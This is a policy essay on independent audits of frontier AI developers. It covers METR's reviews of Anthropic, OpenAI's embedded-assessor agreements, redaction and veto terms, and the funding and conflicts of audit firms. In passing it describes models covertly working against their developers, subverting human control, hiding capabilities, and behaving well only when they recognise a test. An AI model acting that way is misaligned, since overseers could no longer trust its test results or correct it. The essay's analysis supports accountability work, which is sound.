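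Anthropic deserves some credit for not using its veto. The veto could still have affected the review, since assessors who know that a company can block publication may write more cautiously. Jurkovic and colleagues' criticisms don't read as if this happened, but nobody can compare their review with the one they would have written without a veto.

The largest study so far appeared on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 27 person-weeks, compared with less than four on site for the Hugging Face investigation.

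METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

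METR's main calculation from benchmark scores gives a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the result was 1.4. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others are. METR used its inside evidence to choose between such readings, and outsiders can't check the choice.

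Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster and so worsen the risks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The argument is plausible, but McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic would also have a commercial reason to hide the same information, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each reason contributed.

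The report is weak evidence that Anthropic lets bad news through, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and investors might well be pleased to hear that its models were improving twice as fast. A finding published alongside it is better evidence. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but it thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold by then. This finding was clearly unwelcome, and Anthropic's redaction rights did not keep it from the public.

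Neither November report tests the terms Anthropic announced in October. McCandlish said the work on acceleration began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. OpenAI said the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord on AI safety. The table compares their terms. A dash means that no source cited here gives that term.

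| Term | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | — | Six weeks from early December | — |
| Scope | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably a test of its monitoring | Quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Monitoring and debugging training runs |
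| Payment | — | None, under its general policy | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | — |
| OpenAI approves assessor's staff | — | — | Yes | — |
| Contact with employees | Those OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | — | Only those OpenAI has approved, according to Mother Jones | — |
| Redaction right | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | — | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information | — |
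| Attestation of what employees say | Required, unless Apollo can establish the finding independently | — | — | — |
| Unreleased models | Access to some | Access to versions saved during the run | Access to at least one, but no publication of results on internal-only models | Access to internal models |
| Escalation | — | — | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee | — |

Apollo is sending six researchers to OpenAI and plans two reports. The first will cover whether training rewarded models for subverting human control. The second will cover whether models attempt this in tests or internal use, and whether anyone could detect it. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to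 assess AI safety*.

METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. METR can set its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to. OpenAI noted that this examination would be less extensive than the kind of assessment METR proposed in October, which called for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

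Goodfire's role is the furthest from an audit. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Goodfire may do very useful work at OpenAI, but a reader looking for an independent opinion should give more weight to the other three.

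None of the four can have finished its work yet. Transluce's six weeks run into mid-January 2027, and it hopes to begin a more complete assessment early that year.

### How an unfavourable finding would reach the public

Suppose Transluce reads the transcripts of an OpenAI deception test and finds that the model sometimes behaved well only because it recognised the test.

Transluce might ask for transcripts of further tests to learn how often this happens, but OpenAI can refuse. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to publish its requests, which ones OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

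Suppose OpenAI agrees, and Transluce finds that a released model recognised the test in 20% of runs, while a newer, internal-only model did so in 60%. Transluce could publish the first figure but not the second, so readers would learn that the test has a flaw but not that the flaw is three times as common in the newer model.

OpenAI then receives the draft before publication and might ask Transluce to remove the test design and transcript quotations, since both are non-public. If Transluce thinks the request goes too far, it can complain to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

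The committee also gets the complete report, including the 60%, and can delay a release, so the finding would reach people who could act on it. The public would get the 20%, probably with few examples, and Transluce could say that OpenAI's restrictions had meaningfully affected its conclusions. A careful reader might suspect that the newer model did worse, but could not tell how much worse.

The rule on internal-only models also affects how people should read a favourable report. Transluce would publish nothing about such a model whether it did well or badly, so readers can't infer anything about the model's safety from the lack of a report. Such a ban is avoidable, since METR's November report on Anthropic discussed several unreleased models under codenames, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes.

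Apollo's terms would matter more if the finding came from an employee. Suppose an OpenAI engineer wants to tell Apollo that colleagues have known about the flawed test for months. If the engineer isn't on the approved list, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so the engineer can't speak in confidence. Few employees are likely to approach Apollo on those terms after OpenAI's dismissals in October.

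If the engineer is on the list, Apollo can hear the story but can't publish it until OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo establishes the fact independently, perhaps from a dated document. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The attestation rule has a reasonable purpose, because an employee can be mistaken or hold a grudge. But it relies on the company to confirm evidence against itself, and a refusal doesn't show whether the claim is false or merely embarrassing. It would be fairer to let Apollo publish the claim as unconfirmed, without the employee's name, and print OpenAI's answer beside it.

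### Does OpenAI have a veto?

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI has "final say on much of what is being investigated". The objection is largely right about access, since OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, and decides whether Transluce gets anything beyond what the agreement lists.

OpenAI does not have a general power to block reports it dislikes. Transluce has editorial control over its report, and Apollo's terms rule out redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable. However, Transluce cannot publish results from internal-only models, which in effect gives OpenAI a complete veto over those findings.

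OpenAI's power over the remaining evidence is less clear. It can "request" redactions, which suggests that an assessor could refuse. But Transluce also calls this an important restriction, and doesn't say who decides if the two sides still disagree after escalation. UA.News reports that OpenAI will be able to limit the evidence available to support Apollo's conclusions. A developer that controls the evidence can weaken a conclusion without changing it, since readers are less likely to believe a serious accusation without examples.

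By the same standard, Anthropic holds a veto over what assessors in its first tier, including SecureBio, publish, because they need its approval. It gave up its veto over METR in October but kept the final decision on what may be redacted.

### Employee-like access and trade secrets

Many safety researchers object that OpenAI's agreements fall far short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She values interviews because employees can tell assessors what the assessors have overlooked.

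The critics are very likely right about this. Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz also concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, though he is glad it chose credible assessors when it didn't have to choose any.

OpenAI responded that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its spokesperson said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can ask OpenAI to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims.

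Starting with narrow access has some merit, because six weeks of unlimited access could leave a small team with more material than it can read, as happened in the Hugging Face investigation. But OpenAI chose the limits, and only part of what it withholds would take much time to examine. For example, an assessor could benefit from searching Slack for the name of one test without reading the rest.

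Developers also have reason to worry about trade secrets. They fear that assessors could take what they learn to a rival, and assessors can be hacked. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models in March, and in May probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR investigated and found no sign that they had obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, according to *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026), and Anthropic requires the six embedded staff to keep their work from the rest of METR.

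The need for secrecy justifies some of OpenAI's terms better than others. It is a good reason to keep devices on the premises, screen the assessor's staff, and remove technical details from a report. It is a weaker reason to stop an assessor from publishing how often an unreleased model misbehaved, since a rival could hardly use that number to build anything. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI has to know which employees want to talk to Apollo, when Apollo's staff are already bound to protect what they learn.

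Anthropic has similar secrets and gives METR much wider access, which suggests that OpenAI could give wider access too. But the November report shows that wide access doesn't guarantee a report that outsiders can check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) had warned in September against relying on assessors' judgement in this way. She argues that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so assessors can simply verify very little, and that standards can't develop while the reasoning stays hidden.

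A second assessor with the same access could check METR's reading of the evidence without revealing anything to competitors. Anthropic says it eventually wants several assessors in its third tier, each publishing its own analysis. If they independently agreed, the public would have a better reason to trust their conclusions. This would only partly answer Cotra, because researchers outside those few teams still couldn't use the evidence to develop better methods.

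## How could today's outside red teams become an independent auditing profession?

Anthropic says it eventually wants several assessors with access as wide as METR's, but few organisations could do the work. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of the policy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Most are small, and those that test frontier models mostly got started because developers invited outsiders in.

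### From invited experts to specialist organisations

OpenAI asked outside experts to attack its image generator DALL-E 2 before releasing it in 2022, and more than 50 experts helped test GPT-4 before its launch in March 2023. That July, OpenAI and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. According to the text OpenAI published, they promised "internal and external red-teaming", drawing on independent experts, for every major public release of a model more powerful than any available at the time. The companies could still choose and pay the experts and decide what they could publish.

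Public exercises brought in many more testers. At the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas in August 2023, about 2,200 people attacked eight language models in 50-minute turns. A crowd like that can find many kinds of failure, but probably not one that takes a skilled person several days to produce. In September, OpenAI invited experts to join its Red Teaming Network, a pool of testers it could call on throughout a model's development. It paid members and required them to sign confidentiality agreements. The network made outside red-teaming more regular, but OpenAI still chose the testers.

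Specialist organisations have their own staff and methods and publish their own conclusions. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 partly because she felt a neutral third party should develop evaluations, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. She started what became METR, working alone inside another nonprofit. METR became a separate organisation in December 2023 and had 20 employees by March 2024.

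Even a specialist with its own methods can depend on very few developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 assessments of models from March 2023 to September 2026. Developers cooperated in 12 of them, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered models that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba had released for anyone to download. METR has also worked with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on other projects, so the list understates its range. But the list shows how hard it is to test a leading closed model without its developer's help.

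### Who does the work now

METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, but its funding has grown substantially. In August 2026 it announced that donors had committed about $71 million over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC (2026). Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR refuses payment from AI companies and donations from employees of frontier developers.

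Other nonprofits have different rules about whose money they accept. AVERI, the auditing research institute founded by Miles Brundage, accepts donations from current and former employees of frontier developers as long as they aren't executives. Brundage says these donors "would love to see more accountability" (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). He may be right, but they may also own shares in the companies AVERI wants audited.

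Donors can also have less obvious ties to AI companies, so refusing company money doesn't separate an evaluator from everyone with a stake in them. METR has received money recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led an early investment round in Anthropic. Tallinn has warned about dangers from AI for years, and nothing suggests that he influences METR's findings.

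A nonprofit can depend on one donor much as a commercial tester depends on one client. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that measures AI progress, received $22.7 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone, according to its *Support us*. Coefficient Giving also funds AVERI. If a few large donors changed their priorities, several organisations could lose funding at once.

Commercial testers get their starting capital from investors. Vals AI, which measures how well models do industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. *Investing in Vals*, by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, compares the need for an independent scorekeeper in AI with the roles of Moody's, Standard & Poor's and financial auditors. But Standard & Poor's ratings changed when it began charging issuers, which makes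 the comparison less reassuring. Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in AI developers, including OpenAI, so it has money in both Vals and a company that Vals scores.

Security, consulting and certification firms have entered the field too. Irregular, a security company that tests what models can do in cyberattacks, has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the firm's work at Anthropic. In 2025, the certification firm Schellman certified that Anthropic met ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certification covers Anthropic's management procedures but not whether a particular model is dangerous.

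| Type | Example | Size | Who provides the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | METR | Under 50 full-time staff | Donors, with a small government contract |
| Commercial tester | Vals AI | About 30 staff | Investors and customers |
| Security firm | Irregular | Small specialist company | Investors and customers |
| Consulting firm | Accenture, with Faculty | Over 700,000 staff, few of them on this work | Anthropic, for the embedded work |
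| Certification firm | Schellman | Established auditing firm | The companies it certifies |
| Government institute | UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff in 2025 | Taxpayers |

The UK institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million, and its staff don't need to win clients. It still can't test developers' unreleased models without their agreement.

### Boilers, light bulbs and banks

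Three older inspection industries also began with little more than a few experts and a danger that worried people. In 1865, a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that a qualified technician could have spotted the fault, but regular inspections were not yet common. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the first TÜV, one of the inspection bodies that now check German cars, medical devices and many other products.

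Boiler owners wanted the inspections because an explosion could destroy their factories. Inspectors worked for the association rather than for the boiler's owner, and no single owner paid for the service. The association also insured the boilers, so it stood to lose money if its inspectors missed a crack. Later, German authorities accepted its inspections in place of state inspections, which gave other owners a reason to join similar associations.

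Not all of TÜV's later businesses had these safeguards. TÜV groups now compete for clients around the world. In 2018, TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary, working for the mine owner Vale, certified that a mining dam at Brumadinho was stable. The dam collapsed in January 2019 and killed 270 people. One of the subsidiary's engineers told investigators that he had felt pressure from Vale to sign, though TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. Vale was a client that the subsidiary could lose, and AI assessors are in a similar position today.

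Frontier developers have less reason than boiler owners to create such an association. A brewery owner risked his own building and workers, but much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people with no connection to the developer. The TÜV example therefore suggests how a joint inspectorate could work, but gives less reason to expect that developers will set one up unprompted.

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began with fire insurers, who worried about the displays of new electric lighting at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair. The electrical engineer William Henry Merrill inspected the displays, and the following year insurers' associations paid for him to open a testing laboratory. Manufacturers later paid to have their products tested because insurers and city inspectors looked for the UL label, and products without it were harder to sell.

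UL took money from the companies it judged, but it had thousands of customers and could afford to lose one. It wrote down its standards, which made it harder to favour one manufacturer over another. Its inspectors also visited factories to check that the goods on sale matched the sample tested in the laboratory. An AI auditor similarly needs to check that the model a company deploys is the version the auditor tested.

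American workplace rules now require many kinds of electrical equipment to be approved by a recognised laboratory that is completely independent of the equipment's makers and sellers. UL is no longer the only laboratory in this market. Its testing business became a for-profit company in 2012 and sold shares to the public in 2024, while its standards work stayed in a separate nonprofit.

Penetration testing is the closest of the three to AI red-teaming. A company hires people to break into its computers and report how they did it. Demand grew partly because payment card companies required many businesses that handle card data to run regular tests, and the British government wanted approved testers for its own systems. But buyers couldn't easily tell good testers from bad ones. In 2006, British testing companies formed CREST, a nonprofit that checks firms' methods and how they protect data,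 and sets exams for individual testers.

The Bank of England built on this in 2014 with CBEST, a scheme for testing important financial firms. A test goes roughly as follows.

1. A regulator and a bank agree which of the bank's services to test. A few people at the bank manage the exercise without telling the staff who defend its systems.
2. An accredited intelligence company studies who might attack the bank and writes realistic scenarios.
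3. Accredited penetration testers carry out the attacks on the bank's live systems.
4. The bank agrees with its regulator on a plan to fix the weaknesses.

The bank chooses and pays both companies, but CBEST limits the influence this gives the bank, because the regulator follows the test and sees the results. A company that loses its accreditation also loses access to this market. The main drawback is that customers can't look up how their own bank did, although the regulators publish general lessons from many tests.

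CBEST has an outside company write the attack scenarios, whereas OpenAI's own staff usually first choose what its red teams should test. An AI version of CBEST could have a group of biologists decide which steps in making a weapon to examine, and a second group test the model on those steps. The developer might object that a scenario was unrealistic or revealed a dangerous secret, but it couldn't quietly leave out an awkward one.

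In all three industries, a company that refused an inspection could lose insurance, customers or its regulator's approval, but a frontier developer that refuses an audit loses little beyond some public goodwill. Fortune mentions that insurers and investors could demand audits, and one of AVERI's funders is an insurance start-up, the AI Underwriting Company. Suppose a developer pays 4% of the insured amount each year for liability cover, and an insurer cuts that premium by a quarter if the developer passes an audit. A $5 million audit would pay for itself only if the developer bought at least $500 million of cover. Fire insurers could use years of claims to estimate how much a safer product would save them, but AI insurers have few claims to go on, and the losses from a catastrophe could exceed the limit of any policy they sold.

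### Four ways to build the firms

An audit firm that works only for frontier developers will probably depend too much on each of them. The accountants' ethics code requires extra safeguards if one listed client supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years in a row. A firm whose clients pay equal fees needs at least seven of them to stay below that threshold. Only a few frontier developers take part in outside assessment, so an AI audit firm would need other business or funding that doesn't come from clients.

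**A developer's red team could become a separate company.** Its staff would already know how frontier models fail and where a developer keeps the evidence. But they would be judging former colleagues, and perhaps safeguards they had helped to design. If the team had 60 people and cost $30 million a year, all paid by its old employer, it would need $200 million in annual revenue before that contract fell to 15% of the total. The team would also need new owners, and staff would have to sell their shares in the old employer. Rival developers might still refuse to share their secrets with it, which would leave it with one client even if it were formally independent.

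**Nonprofits could grow.** They have no shareholders who profit from a sale, and METR has shown that donors will fund a good deal of work. AVERI has budgeted $13 million for 14 staff over two years, or about $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, METR's new commitments would support 50 people for about three years. That would let METR plan ahead, but not follow every frontier developer closely. Nonprofits would need long-term grants from a wider range of donors, and enough money to keep staff whom developers want to hire.

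In January 2026, Apollo Research announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, because it had decided it could not grow enough as a nonprofit (Apollo Research, 2026). It took money from investors and set up a team to sell software that monitors AI agents. Its board is planned to have six seats, with two reserved for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put its mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo holds the first of these two seats. At the time of the announcement, the board had only three seats, so the other two directors could outvote him.

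The software could create a new conflict of interest. Apollo wants to sell it first to companies that build or use the most advanced AI agents, which could include companies it assesses. If a developer bought the software, Apollo might have to judge safeguards that relied on its own product. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo previously helped OpenAI stress-test training meant to prevent scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. That work gave Apollo useful experience for its present assessment, but may make it harder for Apollo to criticise methods it has already examined. Keeping the product and assessment teams apart would help, as would a rule against assessing any developer that buys the software.

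**Accounting, consulting or certification firms could bring in specialists.** These firms know how to check records, supervise large teams and take legal responsibility for a signed opinion. They also have so many other clients that losing one AI developer would hardly hurt them. But they often sell other services to the companies they would audit. Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators wrote in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess.

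A subcontracted specialist would depend on the lead firm as well as the developer. Suppose a small biology group finds that a model can help a novice make a toxin, but the lead firm has a large consulting contract with the developer and wants the group to soften its wording. If the group refused, it could lose its next contract. The subcontract should therefore let specialists publish a disagreement with the final report, under the same rules on disclosing dangerous details as everyone else.

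**Licensed security testers could extend their work to AI.** They already know how to attack a client's systems under strict rules and report what they found. Most of their revenue comes from banks, hospitals and other clients outside the AI industry, so they could refuse a developer's unreasonable terms. They would need to learn about deception and biological risks, or work with specialists. Someone would also have to write exams for the new skills.

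Even red teams' usual work can be expensive. One tester told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that his team would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws to test responsibly whether a model could exploit them. Information about each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. METR's total contributions for 2024 were only about seven times the higher figure. When the tester raised the problem with one frontier developer, the company suggested that its model could search the open internet for new flaws.

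The table shows which ties would probably remain under each route. The entries are judgements, since no one has yet built a full audit profession by any of these routes.

| Route | Shares in developers | Former colleagues | Dependence on one client | Hold that developers keep through access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red team becomes a company | Common unless staff sell | Nearly everyone | Very high at first | Strong, because rivals may refuse access |
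| Nonprofits grow | Some staff and donors | Many | Low for money, if donors vary | Strong, because frontier models are their main work |
| Large firms use specialists | More likely among specialists | Some | Low for the firm, high for specialists | Weaker for the firm, strong for specialists |
| Security testers extend into AI | Probably few | Few at first | Low | Weaker, because they have other work |

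A combination looks better than any one route. A security or certification firm could lead the audit and sign the conclusion, since it would have the least to lose by upsetting the developer. Nonprofits could design the hardest tests and say publicly if they disagreed.

No route gives an auditor the right to see an unreleased model, and the need for that access is growing. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told Axios that public release is no longer the important barrier to harm. Some evaluators now want outsiders to test models during training. Security testers usually leave after a fixed project, but to monitor a long training run they would have to stay or return often, and they could do so only as long as the developer allowed it.

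### When someone buys the evaluator

An evaluator can also lose its independence suddenly if someone buys it. Scale AI announced in February 2025 that it would develop tests with the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Developers of any size could have Scale test their models and choose whether to share the results with the government. Scale described itself as the institute's first independent evaluator of this kind, although it also sold training data to AI developers.

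In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Meta now part-owned a company that might test its models. OpenAI and Google reportedly cut back their business with Scale, which shows how quickly rivals can stop trusting a company that handles their sensitive information. No public evidence suggests that Scale changed a test result for Meta, but a reasonable outsider would no longer call it independent of Meta.

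The government could have guarded against this with a clause that ended Scale's role if a developer bought a large stake. Similar clauses would help with smaller companies. Security vendors have bought several start-ups that test or protect AI systems. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and in 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI and Check Point bought Lakera. These purchases can give good testers more money and customers, but a vendor that sells both defences and tests has a reason not to discover that its own defences fail.

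AI developers are buying testing companies as well. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, which makes widely used software for red-teaming AI applications. The software can still be useful inside OpenAI, and outsiders can inspect the open-source version, but Promptfoo's staff can no longer offer an independent opinion on OpenAI's products.

The hope of being bought could influence an evaluator even if no offer ever arrives. OpenAI reportedly considered paying roughly $5 billion for Goodfire. For an evaluator's owners, even a 1% chance of such an offer would be worth $50 million, probably far more than a year's audit fees. In the earlier inequality, that hope adds to L, the amount an auditor could lose by reporting a fault. Unlike the owners of a public benefit corporation, a nonprofit's staff can't sell the organization for their own profit. An audit company could get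 part of that protection if its charter forbade any sale to a developer.

### Too few experts, with too many ties

More funding can produce more audits only if there are enough people to do them. METR has assigned six employees to Anthropic, which is at least 12% of its full-time staff. The same arrangement at five AI developers would take 30 people, leaving no more than 20 for METR's other work. Hiring from developers is the fastest way to grow, but many people with the right experience own shares in the company they would leave.

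Koivula and Tlaie point out that employees often can't sell those shares for some time. Suppose a new auditor owns $2 million of shares in a former employer and believes that a critical report would cut the share price by 5%. Publishing it would cost the auditor $100,000. Moving this person to audits of other developers would replace this conflict with another, because a harsh report about a rival could make the shares more valuable. Someone who can't sell should probably not judge any frontier developer, though they could still train colleagues or build testing tools.

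Auditors who sell their shares in a former employer can still have other ties to it. Barnes has said that she sold all her OpenAI equity to limit real or perceived conflicts with METR's work, but that she had signed an agreement not to disparage the company when she left. She believes the agreement is unlikely to be enforceable. An audit firm should ask new staff about such agreements and get a written release from the former employer, because a promise not to criticise a company is incompatible with auditing it.

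The hope of a future job can sway outside auditors as it does internal ones, and developers can usually pay more than nonprofits. A cooling-off period would weaken this incentive, but it would also deter some good applicants. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols for outside assessors. If developers applied the same rules to their own hiring, evaluators wouldn't have to rely entirely on their staff to turn down attractive offers.

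Audit firms could also use scarce experts more carefully. Judging whether a model is hiding what it can do may take someone who has trained such models. Checking that a developer tested the version it released, or fixed a fault by the promised date, takes patience and some technical skill but far less specialist knowledge. If an audit needs ten people and only three must be frontier specialists, 30 specialists could staff ten audits at once instead of three. The other seven on each team could come from security, aviation or medical-device testing, and people from those fields are less likely to have worked for an AI developer or to own its shares.

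## Who should choose and pay the auditor?

The party that chooses an auditor usually also pays it and can end the engagement.

A developer that chooses its auditor can look for a lenient one. If it also pays the auditor, it can offer too little for thorough work. If it can end the engagement, it can punish the auditor for an unwelcome finding, and the auditor knows this from the start. The Gujarat experiment took both choice and payment away from factories at the same time, so it can't separate their effects, but the study of brands' suppliers gives some reason to worry more about who chooses the auditor than about who pays.

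The table shows who would usually hold each power under six schemes.

| Scheme | Chooses the auditor | Pays | Can end the engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee-pays | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Pooled industry fund | The fund | Developers, through the fund | The fund |
| Government levy | A public body | Developers, by law | The public body |
| Public funding | Government | Taxpayers | Government |
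| Philanthropy | The assessor and the developer, by agreement | Donors | Donors, the assessor or the developer |
| Insurance | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | The insurer, or a developer that changes insurers |

Unless a law compels access, a developer can also end an audit under any of these schemes by refusing to let the auditor in.

### When the developer pays

Under the auditee-pays model, the developer hires the auditor and pays the fee. This puts the cost on the company that creates the risk and requires no new institution. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Illinois has chosen this model in a law that requires large frontier developers to commission their own audits from 2028.

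The drawback is that the auditor has an incentive to please the client. Brundage and colleagues say payment should never depend on the audit's result, but that this rule alone isn't enough. Suppose a harsh report lowers the chance of renewing a $1 million contract from 90% to 60%. The auditor's expected revenue for the following year then falls by $300,000, even if the contract doesn't tie payment to results.

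In an appendix on alternatives, Brundage and colleagues list payment by insurers, regulator-run funds, business customers in high-stakes sectors, and industry-wide levies. They don't recommend any of these options yet, because there is little evidence about how well they work. But they would already forbid the auditee from paying the auditor at AAL-3, the second highest of their four assurance levels.

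### What audits cost, and how much one client matters

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit, which relies heavily on the company's own statements, would cost about $300,000 to $600,000. An AAL-2 audit, in which auditors spend months gathering most of the evidence themselves, might cost $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits, which need continuous access and special technical checks, could cost several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues stress that their figures are very uncertain, but the figures look plausible. At AVERI's budget of about $460,000 per person per year, METR's six embedded staff at Anthropic would cost about $2.8 million a year.

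A frontier developer can easily afford a $1 million audit. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold in the Illinois law, that is 0.2% of revenue. But the same contract could be a large part of a small audit firm's income.

The accountants' limit on fees from one client is 15%, but some independence rules use 10%. The table compares several possible audit firms against both limits, assuming the firms have no other income.

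| The firm's clients | Share from the largest | Within 15%? | Within 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers paying equally | 50% | No | No |
| Six developers paying equally | 16.7% | No | No |
| Seven developers paying equally | 14.3% | Yes | No |
| Ten developers paying equally | 10% | Yes | Just |
| Six developers, one paying $4 million and five paying $1 million | 44% | No | No |

A firm with six equal clients could meet the limits by finding other work. If each developer paid $1 million, the firm would need about $670,000 from other work to meet the 15% limit and $4 million to meet the 10% limit. If one developer paid $4 million instead, those amounts would rise to about $18 million and $31 million.

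Even six clients per firm is a generous assumption, because six developers may be the whole market. If three firms shared six developers equally, each firm would have two clients and get half its audit income from each client. More competition between auditors would make each firm more dependent on its individual clients, unless it had plenty of business outside frontier AI.

Brundage and colleagues recognise that frontier auditors may be unable to stay within the usual limits, and suggest that AI may need higher ones. Auditors could comply with higher limits more easily, but they would be just as dependent on the companies they audit.

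### Assessors who refuse payment

METR and Transluce take no fee for their work at OpenAI, so they have none to lose. An unpaid assessor can also resign in protest without losing income, which is useful when it has few other ways to pressure a developer.

But the fear of losing access remains, and access can be worth a lot of money even to an assessor that charges nothing. Suppose a nonprofit raises $10 million a year, half of it from donors who give because the nonprofit can examine unreleased models. If one developer provides all of that access, losing it could cost the nonprofit $5 million a year. A limit on revenue from one client would miss this dependence, because the developer pays the nonprofit nothing.

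Donated computing creates a smaller dependence. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs, which is sensible because donors would otherwise be paying OpenAI to let Transluce test its models. But a developer that controls the allowance can limit what testers find. If it cut the allowance from 300,000 test requests to 30,000, the smallest failure rate that testers could rule out would be ten times as high. The two sides should agree on the amount before the work starts, and the developer should not be able to reduce it after seeing early results.

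Many donors fund this work because they think advanced AI could be catastrophic, so an assessor may worry that a reassuring report will disappoint them. This could lead the assessor to overstate risks, the opposite of the bias a developer's fee could create. The assessor could also give less attention to more ordinary harms that interest donors less. Having donors with different views would help, as would publishing the methods before the results.

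Philanthropy is also hard to scale. Koivula and Tlaie call it unpredictable and insufficient for a larger system of assessors. It seems odd, too, for charities to pay to check the products of some of the world's most valuable companies. Refusing payment makes sense while the only alternative is a fee from the developer, but it would be a poor permanent arrangement.

### Funds, levies and taxes

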